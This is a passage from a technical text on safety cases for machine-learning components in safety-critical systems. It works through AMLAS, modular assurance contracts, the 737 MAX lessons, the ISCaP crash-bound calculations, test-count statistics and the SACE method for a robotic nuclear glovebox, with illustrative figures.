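A critic could attack either claim. Engineers know too little about which measures work best on learned models to be sure that a developer has taken all the reasonable ones. There is also little field experience to confirm the numerical targets. The Fraunhofer group responds by proposing to collect data in service, which strengthens the argument over time but cannot help with the decision to deploy the first vehicles.

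### AMLAS applied to the vehicle

The Fraunhofer structure sets out what to prove about the component but gives less guidance on the work needed to prove it. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers that work in more detail. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS, each with a list of documents to produce and a template argument to fill in. Its worked example is a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The table applies the same stages to the factory vehicle.

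| Stage | What the team produces | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the vehicle, the component and the factory, with the safety requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies those requirements in that setting |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on false reports of giving way, and the conditions in which they must hold | The limits capture the intent of the allocated requirements |
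| 3. Data | Separate image sets for development, internal testing and verification | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | A chosen model and a log of the decisions behind it | The type of model, its parameters and the way it was developed are appropriate |
| 5. Verification | Results from images the developers did not use, and mathematical proofs where feasible | The model meets the limits on new inputs |
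| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, and test results from the vehicle's own computer | The component still satisfies its requirements once installed |

The first stage depends on a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which the team has to do outside AMLAS. In the car example, this analysis considers top speed, braking on bad roads and the number of video frames available before the car must stop. It leads to a requirement that the detector recognise a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The template lists the assumption that the system safety process has identified the right requirements. A component case that follows AMLAS therefore starts from a top-down analysis and cannot stand alone. A single overlooked hazard would undermine it, such as a worker who stands still and waves the vehicle through while the trolley behind them sticks out into its path.

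In the second stage, the team can easily choose a measure that hides the dangerous error. Suppose people give way in 900 of 1,000 test encounters. The model judges all of these correctly but wrongly reports giving way in 10 of the other 100. Its accuracy is 99%, yet it misjudges one in ten of the people who do not give way. For the same reason, the Fraunhofer target of "one of N cases" has to specify which cases it counts. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single number can rarely define safe performance. Their own example still combines missed signs, false detections and position errors into one score, so the team must then show that meeting this score satisfies all three original requirements.

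Data for the third stage can be difficult to obtain. The car example lists six conditions, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels. These give up to 1,728 combinations, and the data must include samples of every combination that can occur. For the vehicle, the conditions might be lighting, clothing, camera height and how much of the person is visible. Gestures staged by actors in a bright laboratory would be poor evidence for a dim warehouse. Labels can also be unreliable, because two people looking at the same image may disagree about whether a worker meant to give way. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every labelling error hides a dangerous failure. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, labelling errors alone account for half of a target of 0.002.

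Several candidate models may pass the internal tests in stage four, and the team then has to weigh missed gestures against false detections to choose one. On the factory vehicle, a missed gesture means a short wait, while a false detection can injure somebody. An assessor should check the development log for why the team chose its model, since customers will find a vehicle that waits less often more attractive. Trying hundreds of models on the same internal test images and keeping the one with the best score would count against the claim, because some of that score would be luck.

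Verification should reveal this kind of luck if the developers have not seen the images. It is hard, however, to make the verification images independent of the training images. If the same twenty workers appear in both, the model may have learned their habits and do worse with a new employee. Teams can sometimes also prove mathematically that small disturbances to an image, such as a given amount of fog, will not change the model's answer, but these methods do not yet scale to the size of many industrial neural networks.

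The two approaches also need different verification data. AMLAS allows the verification images to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, because these help expose weaknesses. The Fraunhofer target needs a representative sample, because a failure rate measured mostly on difficult images is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary service. A team using both would need two sets of images, or would need to know how common each kind of case is so that it could weight the results.

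In the final stage, the team installs the model and repeats the verification, because a small on-board computer may need a compressed version that stores numbers less precisely and produces slightly different outputs. Monitoring continues throughout the component's life and can send the team back to the first stage. When another team applied AMLAS to an AI that helps diagnose prostate cancer, use in practice revealed a hazard that the designers had missed: the AI could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

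Other teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. These projects show that people can follow the method, but they don't show that it makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it and name the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question. They also say it must be combined with guidance on the wider system, for which York has a separate method. AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples, so it suits the gesture detector better than a reinforcement-learning controller such as the one at Yokkaichi.

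### Supplier, maker and operator

The gesture detector's supplier will often know little about the vehicle, and the vehicle's maker may never see the operator's factory. Adler and Klaes, who worked on the German AI-auditing project ExamAI, propose connecting the three parties through a modular assurance case. Each party makes its own top claim and states what it needs from the others. The supplier's claim covers the component's properties, the maker's covers the vehicle's intended use, and the operator's covers its actual use at one site.

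Suppose the detector needs enough light to see a person's hands, and a camera at roughly chest height. With illustrative figures, the three claims might be:

| Party | Top claim | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The detector wrongly reports giving way in at most 0.15% of encounters with people who are not giving way | At least 200 lux of light on the person, and a camera 1.2 to 1.6 metres above the floor |
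| Vehicle maker | The vehicle is acceptably safe for carrying pallets indoors | At least 200 lux wherever vehicles and people meet |
| Operator | The vehicles are acceptably safe in this warehouse | Lighting that stays above 200 lux on every shift |

The maker meets the camera-height condition by mounting the camera at 1.4 metres, which removes that condition from the list. It cannot control the customer's lamps, so it passes that condition on. Adler and Klaes give a similar example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. No other component can guarantee that the heat will show through a worker's clothes, so the site may have to restrict what people wear.

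Suppose the operator measures 300 lux when the vehicles arrive. A year later, its electricians install lamps that dim to 50 lux in quiet aisles. The supplier's and the maker's claims remain true because they cover only lighting of at least 200 lux. The operator's claim is no longer supported, and the electricians may never have heard of the safety case.

Kläs and colleagues provide a way to estimate the damage. They assume that a component always fails outside its tested conditions, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything that lies outside them. If p_in is the failure probability within the tested conditions and s is the share of encounters outside them, the overall failure probability is at most

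p = p_in × (1 − s) + s

In their stop-sign example the target is 0.002. If one case in 2,000 is outside the tested conditions, the component has to achieve about 0.0015 inside them. Give the factory vehicle the same target and suppose the detector just achieves the supplier's 0.0015. If the new lamps leave 2% of the relevant encounters too dark, the bound rises to

0.0015 × 0.98 + 0.02 ≈ 0.0215

which is more than ten times the target. The detector may in fact work well at 50 lux, but nobody has evidence that it does.

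A light sensor could solve much of the problem. Below 200 lux, the vehicle would ignore the gesture detector and use the full 3.3-metre scanner zone. If this worked in 99% of the dark encounters, the bound would fall to about 0.0017, but the vehicle would stop more often. The sensor would have to measure the light on the person, not just on the vehicle. Kläs and colleagues accept this kind of calculation for conditions that a simple measurement can check. They also recommend more advanced detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs, but advise against quantifying their effect in the safety argument, because their success rate on such inputs is unknown.

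Adler and Klaes would also attach a safety performance indicator to the lighting assumption. The vehicle could record the light level at each encounter and alert the operator if the level fell below 200 lux in more than one in 2,000 encounters. On a busy site, this would reveal the effect of the new lamps within days, but only because somebody had already listed light as a condition.

A modular case can make it harder for the parties to notice a missing condition. Suppliers may want to withhold the details of their arguments to protect intellectual property. But the supplier knows what causes detection errors and the operator knows what happens on the night shift, so each could find flaws that the other would miss. Participants in the ExamAI discussions also said that auditors lack objective criteria for accepting a case and may reach different verdicts. Few people know both safety engineering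 and data science well enough to review the whole chain.

### When every part meets its specification

The main objection to building a safety case from components is associated with Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system. Software makes harmful interactions between components more likely because it connects parts that used to be separate. Software can also reliably meet a flawed requirement, and more careful development does not fix that.

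The Boeing 737 MAX is a prominent example, although its software was conventional. Boeing added a function to the flight-control computer, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected MCAS had acted on readings from a single faulty sensor. MCAS itself responded to the false readings much as its designers intended.

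The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the approval process handled individual changes to the aircraft effectively but did not adequately address their combined effects. Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later modified it to act at low speeds as well. The panel asked whether poor communication had kept people from examining the consequences of this modification. It recommended a top-down evaluation of how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

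Supporters of modular cases can reply with assumption-and-guarantee contracts, under which a component guarantees G if assumption A holds. An engineer can combine contracts when another party's guarantee or an on-site check covers each assumption, as in the lighting example. Contracts deal with part of Leveson's objection because they turn a dependence between components into a written obligation. If the supplier changed what the detector guarantees, the maker would know which parts of its own case to recheck. A similar discipline might have exposed the effects of the change to MCAS.

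A documented assumption can still be wrong. The hazard assessments for the 737 MAX contained assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and respond to unintended MCAS operation. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, was concerned that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as assumed. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, also covers how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. Assigning a task to a person in a contract does not guarantee that they will manage it under those conditions.

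Checking contracts also cannot show that a guarantee is the wrong one. Suppose one factory vehicle is following another along an aisle. A worker waves the first one through, intending to cross behind it. The second vehicle sees the same gesture and drives on as the worker steps out. Its detector has met the Fraunhofer target, because it reported a real signal. The camera height, lighting and brakes are all as promised, so every contract holds.

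An engineer who started from the hazard would have a better chance of finding this. Engineers use Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for situations in which a control action becomes unsafe even though no component has failed. An engineer applying it to the command to drive on might ask whom the worker was waving at. The supplier's requirement would then change from detecting a right-of-way signal to detecting one meant for this vehicle, and the team would need new labels, new tests and probably images showing more than one vehicle.

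Boeing had to connect its top-down and bottom-up safety analyses before the 737 MAX could return to service. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes a document in which Boeing explained how hazard assessments for the aircraft and its systems formed a top-down analysis, and how a bottom-up failure analysis verified it. The board accepted the analysis. For the factory vehicle, the equivalent would be to give the completed detector case back to the engineers who analysed the whole site, so they could check whether its guarantees still cover the hazards they found.

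## Connecting component test results to a system-level risk target

Risk analysis of a whole site counts accidents per year, while tests of a learned detector count the images it gets wrong. Engineers must convert one figure into the other before the test results can support the site's safety case. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that published safety cases tend to leave this step out. It cites a template for autonomous vehicles with sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

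### One bound for both directions

Salay and colleagues propose the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for road vehicles that connects the safety case for the whole vehicle to the component-level case for its perception. The top claim is that the probability of a crash due to misperception stays below a bound γ. All the steps below that claim are mathematical, and only the lowest claims depend on judgement about evidence.

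Engineers start from the vehicle's hazard analysis. For each dangerous situation, such as approaching a stopped car, they work out which sequences of perception errors could cause a crash. The bounds then combine as

γ ≥ γ_res + Σ (E_i × M_i × C_i)

where E_i limits how often situation i arises, M_i the chance that the component makes a dangerous sequence of errors in it, and C_i the chance that such a sequence ends in a crash. The remainder, γ_res, covers crashes that fit none of the situations. Engineers split M_i further by viewing conditions, such as rain or glare, and weight each condition by how common it is.

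In a top-down argument, the vehicle's safety case sets γ as a target. Engineers divide it among the situations, and each share becomes a limit on the detector's error rate. In a bottom-up argument, developers put measured error rates into the same formula to get a conservative estimate of the crash risk. In both cases, they count only errors that can contribute to a crash. Missing a distant parked car lowers a detector's score on an ordinary benchmark, but it may not contribute to a crash.

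The formula could also suit a process plant, although Salay and colleagues do not apply it to one. For a learned estimate of the mixture in column C-1, E would be the frequency of upsets, M the chance that the estimate misleads the controller during one, and C the chance that the trip and relief valves then fail. This is close to the multiplication in layers-of-protection analysis.

### A stopped car ahead

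Salay and colleagues analysed an automated car approaching a stationary one at up to 40 kilometres an hour, in a small city on a clear summer day. A learned detector processes laser-scanner data ten times a second to find vehicles. Using calculations and simulation, they found that a crash would occur only if braking was interrupted for at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The car's tracking software keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames during an approach lasting at most 55 frames.

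| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| The same, with a margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to M | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The contributions add up to about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Multiplying this by the frequency of approaches gives a crash bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. Each frame lasts a tenth of a second, so at 40 kilometres an hour the bound amounts to one crash in about 5,000 kilometres. Several cautious assumptions raise the bound, including that there is a stopped car at every junction and that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash.

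Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the bound, even though the detector did slightly better in them. The team tested only 67 crowded frames, so the margin for sampling error is large. If they had tested 1,479 and found the same 4.5% failure rate, the bound would have been about a ninth as large. Collecting more crowded scenes would therefore be an easier way to reduce the bound than improving the detector.

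The step from single frames to sequences is less cautious because it assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. A detector that misses one frame in twenty at random will almost never miss 14 out of 55. A detector that misses one car in twenty in every frame, and never misses the others, would get the same test score but produce the dangerous sequence in 5% of approaches.

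Salay and colleagues do not give γ_res a value because they analysed only one situation. For a complete safety case, they suggest starting from an American list of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and basing γ_res on the other 0.6%. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. The operator of a single distillation column would have far fewer accidents to build such a list from.

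### Weighting errors by how people use the component

Dong and colleagues apply their hazard study and fault tree to a small underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables, and they test the vehicle in simulation. In one branch of the tree, a misclassified object leads to the vehicle failing to keep a safe distance from the equipment. Engineers try different failure probabilities at the bottom of the tree, and improve components where necessary, until the result at the top is tolerable.

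The case study never puts a number on what risk is tolerable. It suggests deriving one from the record of the human divers and remote operators who do the job now, but notes that a lack of historical data could prevent this. It therefore shows how to divide a target, but does not check the learned component against one.

For the component itself, they estimate the probability that it misclassifies a random input, which they regard as an extension of PFD. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

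λ = Σ (u_i × e_i)

where u_i is the share of real inputs that fall in cell i and e_i is the chance of a wrong answer there. The shares together form the operational profile, a description of how people will use the component. To estimate e_i, the team disturbs an input slightly many times and counts the wrong answers, which measures the component's local robustness. The cells must be small enough for every input in a cell to have the same correct label.

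A simplified version with three large cells shows why the weights matter. The figures are illustrative and describe the gesture detector on the driverless factory vehicle.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Chance of a wrong answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in full view | 90% | 0.0005 | 0.00045 |
| Person partly hidden by pallets | 9% | 0.004 | 0.00036 |
| Low sun through a loading door | 1% | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
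| All encounters | 100% | | 0.00131 |

A test set with equal numbers of each condition would give a failure rate of 0.018, about fourteen times too high. Dong and colleagues note that developers normally collect training data balanced this way, so someone has to adjust the data to match real use.

Dong and colleagues could examine all 62,500 cells in an artificial problem with only two numbers per input. They estimated a misclassification probability of 0.49%, with an upper limit only slightly higher, but an ordinary test of the same classifier gave an error rate of 1.8%. One possible reason for the gap is that the method takes the classifier's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled data, so it counts almost no errors in such a cell even if the classifier is consistently wrong there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier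 has regions of very poor performance, but their upper limit does not allow for the assumption being wrong.

Camera images produce far too many cells to examine them all, so the team compressed each image from the underwater vehicle to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested a random sample of cells. Training the detector on deliberately disturbed images lowered its estimated failure probability. The same approach worked less well on a real ground vehicle that read traffic signs. Average precision, a measure of how well a detector finds and names objects, fell from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and the team warned that such a large drop could make the detector less reliable overall. The method covers only whether the detector names an object correctly. Dong and colleagues leave the object's position, the timing of the detection and movement tracking to future work.

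### Credit for checks during operation

An operational profile describes expected use, and some inputs will fall outside it. Kläs and colleagues, who count every such input as a failure, extend their calculation to give credit for run-time checks. With one very small term restored, it becomes

p = p_in × (1 − s) × (1 − c) + s × (1 − g)

As before, p_in is the failure probability within the tested conditions and s is the share of cases outside them. The new terms are c, the share of failures within those conditions that the component flags as doubtful, and g, the share of cases outside them that a scope check recognises. The table shows how each addition changes the failure rate allowed for the stop-sign detector in tests if the overall target is 0.002.

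| What the argument takes into account | Permitted failure rate in tests |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.0020 |
| One case in 2,000 falls outside the tested conditions | 0.0015 |
| The component also flags 30% of its failures | 0.0021 |
| A location check also recognises 49.5% of the outside cases | 0.0025 |
| One test label in 1,000 is also wrong | 0.0015 |

In this example, the run-time check flags 85 of about 200 failures, or 43%, but the developers claim only 30% because 200 is a small sample. A better detector would make the check's effectiveness harder to measure. If the detector failed only 20 times in 100,000 images, the developers would have too few failures to support a useful value of c. A flag reduces the risk only if the vehicle can respond safely, for example by slowing down or switching to a simpler method.

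The scope check uses satellite positioning to tell whether a car has left Germany, the only country where the developers tested the detector. Border crossings account for half of the cases outside the tested scope, and the check detects 99% of these crossings. A process plant could similarly use ordinary instruments to compare the current feed rate and temperature with the ranges in the test data. Such a check would not detect a new contaminant that no instrument measures.

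### How many tests a claim needs

Each of these calculations depends on a failure rate from tests. Suppose a component has handled n demands without failing. If its true PFD were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is below p, that chance has to be 5% or less, which requires

n ≈ 3 / p

failure-free demands. A claim of 0.001 therefore needs about 3,000 demands and a claim of 0.0001 about 30,000. If one failure occurs and nobody changes the component, the first figure rises to about 4,700.

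A component that meets its reliability claim can easily fail the test meant to demonstrate it. A component with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) just under 0.001 has only about a one in twenty chance of completing 3,000 demands without failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a PFD of about 0.000035, almost thirty times better than the claimed 0.001.

The demands must also be independent and representative. If 3,000 recordings come from 300 upsets on a column, ten from each, they may support a claim little stronger than 0.01. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and that someone must show the system does not change as it runs, for example by accumulating data. At one demand every ten years, column C-1 would take 30,000 years to supply 3,000 real demands. The factory vehicle might have 3,000 encounters within days, but they could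 all involve the same twenty workers.

Two papers from 1993 examined the limits of testing conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that confirming very low failure rates would take an impractical amount of testing. Statistical models that extrapolate from the decline in failures during debugging did not solve the problem. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion and found that good engineering practice and models of the system's structure usually could not supply the missing evidence. Their paper is also the source of the even-odds rule of thumb for failure-free hours.

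Process plants have less demanding targets, but supporting a claimed probability of failure on demand of 0.00001, the lower end of SIL 4, would still require 300,000 failure-free demands. A developer might therefore try to combine two weaker components.

### Two channels and the same difficult input

Suppose two learned channels each have a PFD of 0.001, and the protection fails only if both do. If they fail independently, the pair has a PFD of one in a million. If 5% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both, the PFD is

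0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

which is about fifty times worse. A third channel would hardly help if the same cause defeated it too. The shared part would have to fall to 0.1% of failures before it contributed only one in a million.

Two channels can also fail together without sharing any equipment, because some inputs are difficult for both. Suppose 99% of demands are easy, and each channel fails on one in 10,000 of them. On the remaining 1%, each channel fails 9% of the time. Each channel still has an overall PFD of about 0.001. Even if nothing else links their failures, the probability that both fail is

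0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.09² ≈ 0.00008

or about eighty times the figure that simple multiplication gives. Different training data and network designs may reduce the overlap, but they can't make a badly lit image easy to interpret.

Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence. Under the testing rule, engineers would need about three million failure-free demands on both channels together to demonstrate that the pair fails no more than once in a million demands. Butler and Finelli had made the same objection to combining separately written programs.

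Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from San Francisco, where a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi run by Cruise. They ask whether any test set would have included such a case. Two perception systems trained on ordinary street scenes might both have failed to recognise what had happened. A safety case for the pair would have to explain why cases that are hard for one channel are easy for the other, for example because one measures pressure directly while the other interprets camera images.

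### When test results stop applying

A component's failure rate can change without any change to the component. If the warehouse in the earlier table stacked more pallets, so that 30% of people were partly hidden instead of 9%, the gesture detector's overall failure rate would rise from 0.0013 to 0.0020. The chance of a wrong answer in each condition would stay the same, so an operator could update the calculation by measuring how often each condition now occurs, without repeating the tests. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously while the system runs and watching for sudden changes.

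Conditions that were not in the tests are harder to handle. Kläs and colleagues let s, the share of cases outside the tested conditions, grow over time as road signs and surroundings change, which gives the argument an expiry date. If a detector has a failure rate of 0.0012 within its tested conditions and s grows by 0.0002 a year from zero, the total reaches their target of 0.002 after four years. The date is uncertain because the rate of growth is partly an expert estimate, but the operator can still use it to plan when to test again.

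Tests can also be unrepresentative from the start. Suppose the test set leaves out 0.5% of real conditions and the component fails in 40% of those. Its PFD is then at least 0.002, however many tests of the existing kind it passes. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that people mainly use AI where they cannot fully know the operating conditions in advance. They describe carmakers' efforts to collect every kind of driving scenario, and say it is unclear how to tell when the collection is large enough.

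One of their examples is a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which they attribute to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. If each factor occurred independently in one encounter in twenty, all four would coincide once in 160,000 encounters, and a set of 3,000 tests would probably not include the combination. Missing it would barely affect a claim that the average probability of failure is 0.001, because the combination is so rare. But at a loading bay where white trucks stand against the morning sun every day, it would no longer be rare, and the claim could be badly wrong.

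After retraining, engineers have to restart the count of failure-free demands, but ISCaP limits how much of the rest of the argument they have to redo. The situations, their frequencies and the test sets depend on the perception task, so engineers can usually keep them and recalculate only the claims that use the detector's error rates. They can do this for perception because a new detector can be run on stored images. Stored data are less useful for a learned steam controller because its commands affect what the column does next. The records show how the column responded to the old controller, so engineers need fresh trials or a simulator to test the new one.

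Frequent retraining also gives the team more chances to pass by luck. Suppose it produces twenty versions, each with a PFD of 0.001, and tests every version on 3,000 new demands. The chance that at least one version shows no failures is 64%. Requiring about 6,000 demands for each version would bring the chance back to 5%. Reusing the same 3,000 demands would avoid the need to collect new ones, but developers could then gradually fit the component to them.

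For conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to build up a strong claim from experience. An aircraft maker with strong prior confidence in a design might need 10,000 hours of testing to support the first 100,000 hours of service. Those service hours then support a claim for the following year, when more aircraft are flying. They list software updates among the things that can undermine this method. They also cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a system safer in the long run, even when some repairs are imperfect.

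Retraining a learned component after a failure may make it safer. But to base a claim on service experience, the operator would have to keep each version unchanged until it had received enough demands to support the claim.

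## A whole-system safety case for a robotic nuclear glovebox

A failure-rate target for a learned component is only as reliable as the list of dangerous situations it is based on. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes the first steps in drawing up such a list for a robot that would handle radioactive samples. The team came from the University of York, the engineering company AtkinsRéalis and RAICo, a robotics and AI programme at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. They were preparing the safety case for a trial that Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, was running, and had finished about 40% of the project when they wrote the paper.

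### The glovebox and its tasks

A glovebox is a sealed container with a controlled atmosphere, where people handle hazardous material through gloves built into the wall. Training operators is slow and expensive, and there are often too few of them, so work piles up and tired operators make mistakes. A robot could identify, cut, clean and package each sample without a break, while the operators stayed away from the radiation.

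RAICo fitted a physical glovebox with two robot arms to test remote processing of samples with low radioactivity, but the AI is hypothetical. Wide-angle cameras on the box and a close-up camera on the arm would supply images to a vision system trained on human-labelled images. The system would find the sample and decide how to move it through the process. RAICo already uses similar vision systems in research on picking up and placing objects.

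This mixture gave the safety engineers a real parts list and a real project team to question, without putting anybody at risk. Mulvana and colleagues acknowledge that a working site might have less control over the surroundings and the shape of the samples. They also say that the AI cannot currently cause harm directly but can contribute to it. For example, if it mistakes one object for another, the arm may carry out an unsafe action.

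### Setting the operating context

The team followed SACE, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out its eight stages. The team used the 2022 edition; the 2026 revision mainly changes the last stage, on verification. SACE runs alongside a plant's ordinary safety process and covers the autonomous system down to its subsystems. AMLAS, the university's method for components, takes over for parts that use machine learning.

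The team also considered a standard for automated vehicles and some general guidance on autonomous systems. They chose SACE because it was detailed, was not specific to one industry and worked with existing safety practice. Richard Hawkins and Matt Osborne co-wrote both the SACE guidance and the glovebox paper. The paper's praise for SACE is therefore not independent, though it also reports several weaknesses in the method.

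The first stage defines where the robot will work, what it may do by itself and what situations it will meet. Hawkins and colleagues show why the level of detail matters with the example of an office robot. Its engineers listed "doors" but not what the doors were made of, and so overlooked glass doors, which a laser scanner cannot detect. In a glovebox, a camera might similarly miss a transparent sample holder.

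The three descriptions depended on each other so closely that a small change in one could force the glovebox team to redo the others. Describing every task would have taken too long, so the team described only four: travelling to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying an object. They excluded passing items out of the glovebox, though they knew it was hazardous, because they did not think current technology could do it autonomously.

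### From decisions to hazardous scenarios

In the second stage, the team looked for points where the robot must choose an action. For each one, they compared the real state of the glovebox with the system's estimate of it and considered every available choice. The table applies this analysis to an arm that is carrying an object and may be heading for its own mounting frame.

| Is the frame in the way? | What the system believes | Decision | Outcome |
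|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It is in the way | Stop or go round | No collision |
| Yes | It is in the way | Continue | Collision |
| Yes | The path is clear | Continue | Collision |
| No | The frame is in the way | Stop | Delay, with the sample still in the gripper |
| No | The path is clear | Continue | No collision |

Tests of the vision system could reveal the error in the third row but not the one in the second, where the robot detects the frame but still makes the wrong choice. SACE therefore defines a hazardous scenario by the situation, the real surroundings and the decision, and treats a false belief as one possible cause. The resulting requirement applies to the whole robot, whichever part is at fault.

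The number of rows grows quickly. Each yes-or-no fact about the surroundings has four combinations of reality and belief, so k facts and m possible decisions give

rows = m × 4^k

With four decisions, one fact gives 16 rows, three facts give 256 and five give 4,096. Engineers can discard impossible rows, but Mulvana and colleagues still found many outcomes. They rated each for severity and concentrated on those that could harm people. Because the glovebox is sealed, the possible injuries were limited to cuts, indirect exposure to radiation and, if the whole system failed, direct exposure.

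A sealed box also has few environmental conditions to consider, since its pressure, humidity and lighting are controlled. However, the team found no guidance in SACE on how to show that they had considered every relevant condition, so they relied on peer review.

### One branch of the argument

The third stage turns the hazardous scenarios into a "safe operating concept", a set of requirements on the behaviour of the whole robot. For example, the arm must keep a safe separation from its mounting frame while travelling, because a collision could damage the frame and breach the glovebox's containment. The robot must also ensure that it has the correct tool before it grasps anything, since gripping a radioactive object with the wrong one could spread contamination.

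Mulvana and colleagues say that the separation requirement could lead to requirements on the vision system, but they do not write any. The last two lines below are one way to complete the branch.

- Top claim: the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
  - It is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context.
    - The safe operating concept sufficiently reduces the risk from every hazardous scenario.
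      - Scenario: the arm is carrying an object towards the mounting frame and continues.
        - Requirement on the robot: the arm keeps a safe separation from the frame while travelling.
          - Requirement on the arm's controller: it starts to brake at a distance D from the frame.
          - Requirement on the vision system: it rarely underestimates how far the object sticks out of the gripper.

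The controller does not need a camera to find the frame, which never moves. It can calculate the gripper's position from the angles of the arm's joints. What varies is the object. If the object extends a length L beyond the gripper, the arm must start to brake when the gripper is at a distance of

D = L + v·t + b

from the frame, where v is the arm's speed, t the controller's reaction time and b the braking distance. Suppose the arm moves at 0.25 metres a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes within 20 millimetres. Then D is L plus 70 millimetres. If no sample extends more than 300 millimetres, a fixed distance of 370 millimetres is always enough, and the vision system has no safety role in this scenario.

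With vision, the arm can work closer to the frame. If the system estimates that a sample extends 100 millimetres and the controller adds 20 for error, the arm can approach to within 190 millimetres of the frame. Moving those extra 180 millimetres is safe only if the estimate is never, or almost never, more than 20 millimetres too short.

Engineers can work out how rare such errors must be from the tolerable rate of containment breaches. Suppose, again for illustration, that the site can tolerate one breach from this cause every 10,000 years, and that one in every 1,000 collisions breaches the containment. The site can then tolerate one collision every ten years. If the arm passes close to the frame 1,000 times a year and every serious underestimate causes a collision, the vision system can make at most one such error per 10,000 passes. Supporting the claim that it meets this limit with 95%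 confidence takes about 30,000 representative test passes without a serious error.

The operator can now decide whether 180 millimetres of working space is worth 30,000 tests. The glovebox team noticed that pre-programmed behaviour could easily replace many of the robot's autonomous decisions, and they recommend that anyone who wants to make a process autonomous should have to justify it. Engineers who start with a component-level case for the vision system could spend months assuring an estimate that the robot does not need.

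Very little of the evidence for this branch existed in 2024:

| Step | What the team had |
|---|---|
| The robot is sufficiently safe | No published criterion for what is sufficient |
| The operating context is complete | An analysis of four tasks |
| The list of hazardous scenarios is complete | Decision analysis for those tasks, supported by peer review |
| The arm keeps a safe separation | A requirement in words, without a distance |
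| The vision system's requirement reflects the hazard | No written requirement |
| The vision system and the finished robot meet their requirements | No test results |

SACE leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to define with a UK Law Commission consultation that asked the public how safe self-driving cars should be. The options were as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. Comparing the robot with a glovebox operator would be even harder, because the robot could make more handling mistakes than a person but injure fewer people, with nobody's hands inside the glovebox.

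### When the robot leaves its intended context

The top claim also covers periods when the robot is outside the conditions its designers planned for. Mulvana and colleagues had not reached this stage. Under SACE, they will have to show that the robot detects when it is leaving those conditions, makes the transition safely and keeps the risk low while it is outside them.

Recognition is never perfect, so designers use margins and substitute measurements. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour but treats 12 as its limit, and a car that uses its windscreen wiper sensor to judge whether rain is heavy.

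Ordinary instruments can check the pressure, humidity and light in the glovebox. An unfamiliar sample is harder to detect, because the vision system may confidently classify it as something familiar. Weighing each object in the gripper might expose some of these errors, if the expected samples have known weights that differ enough.

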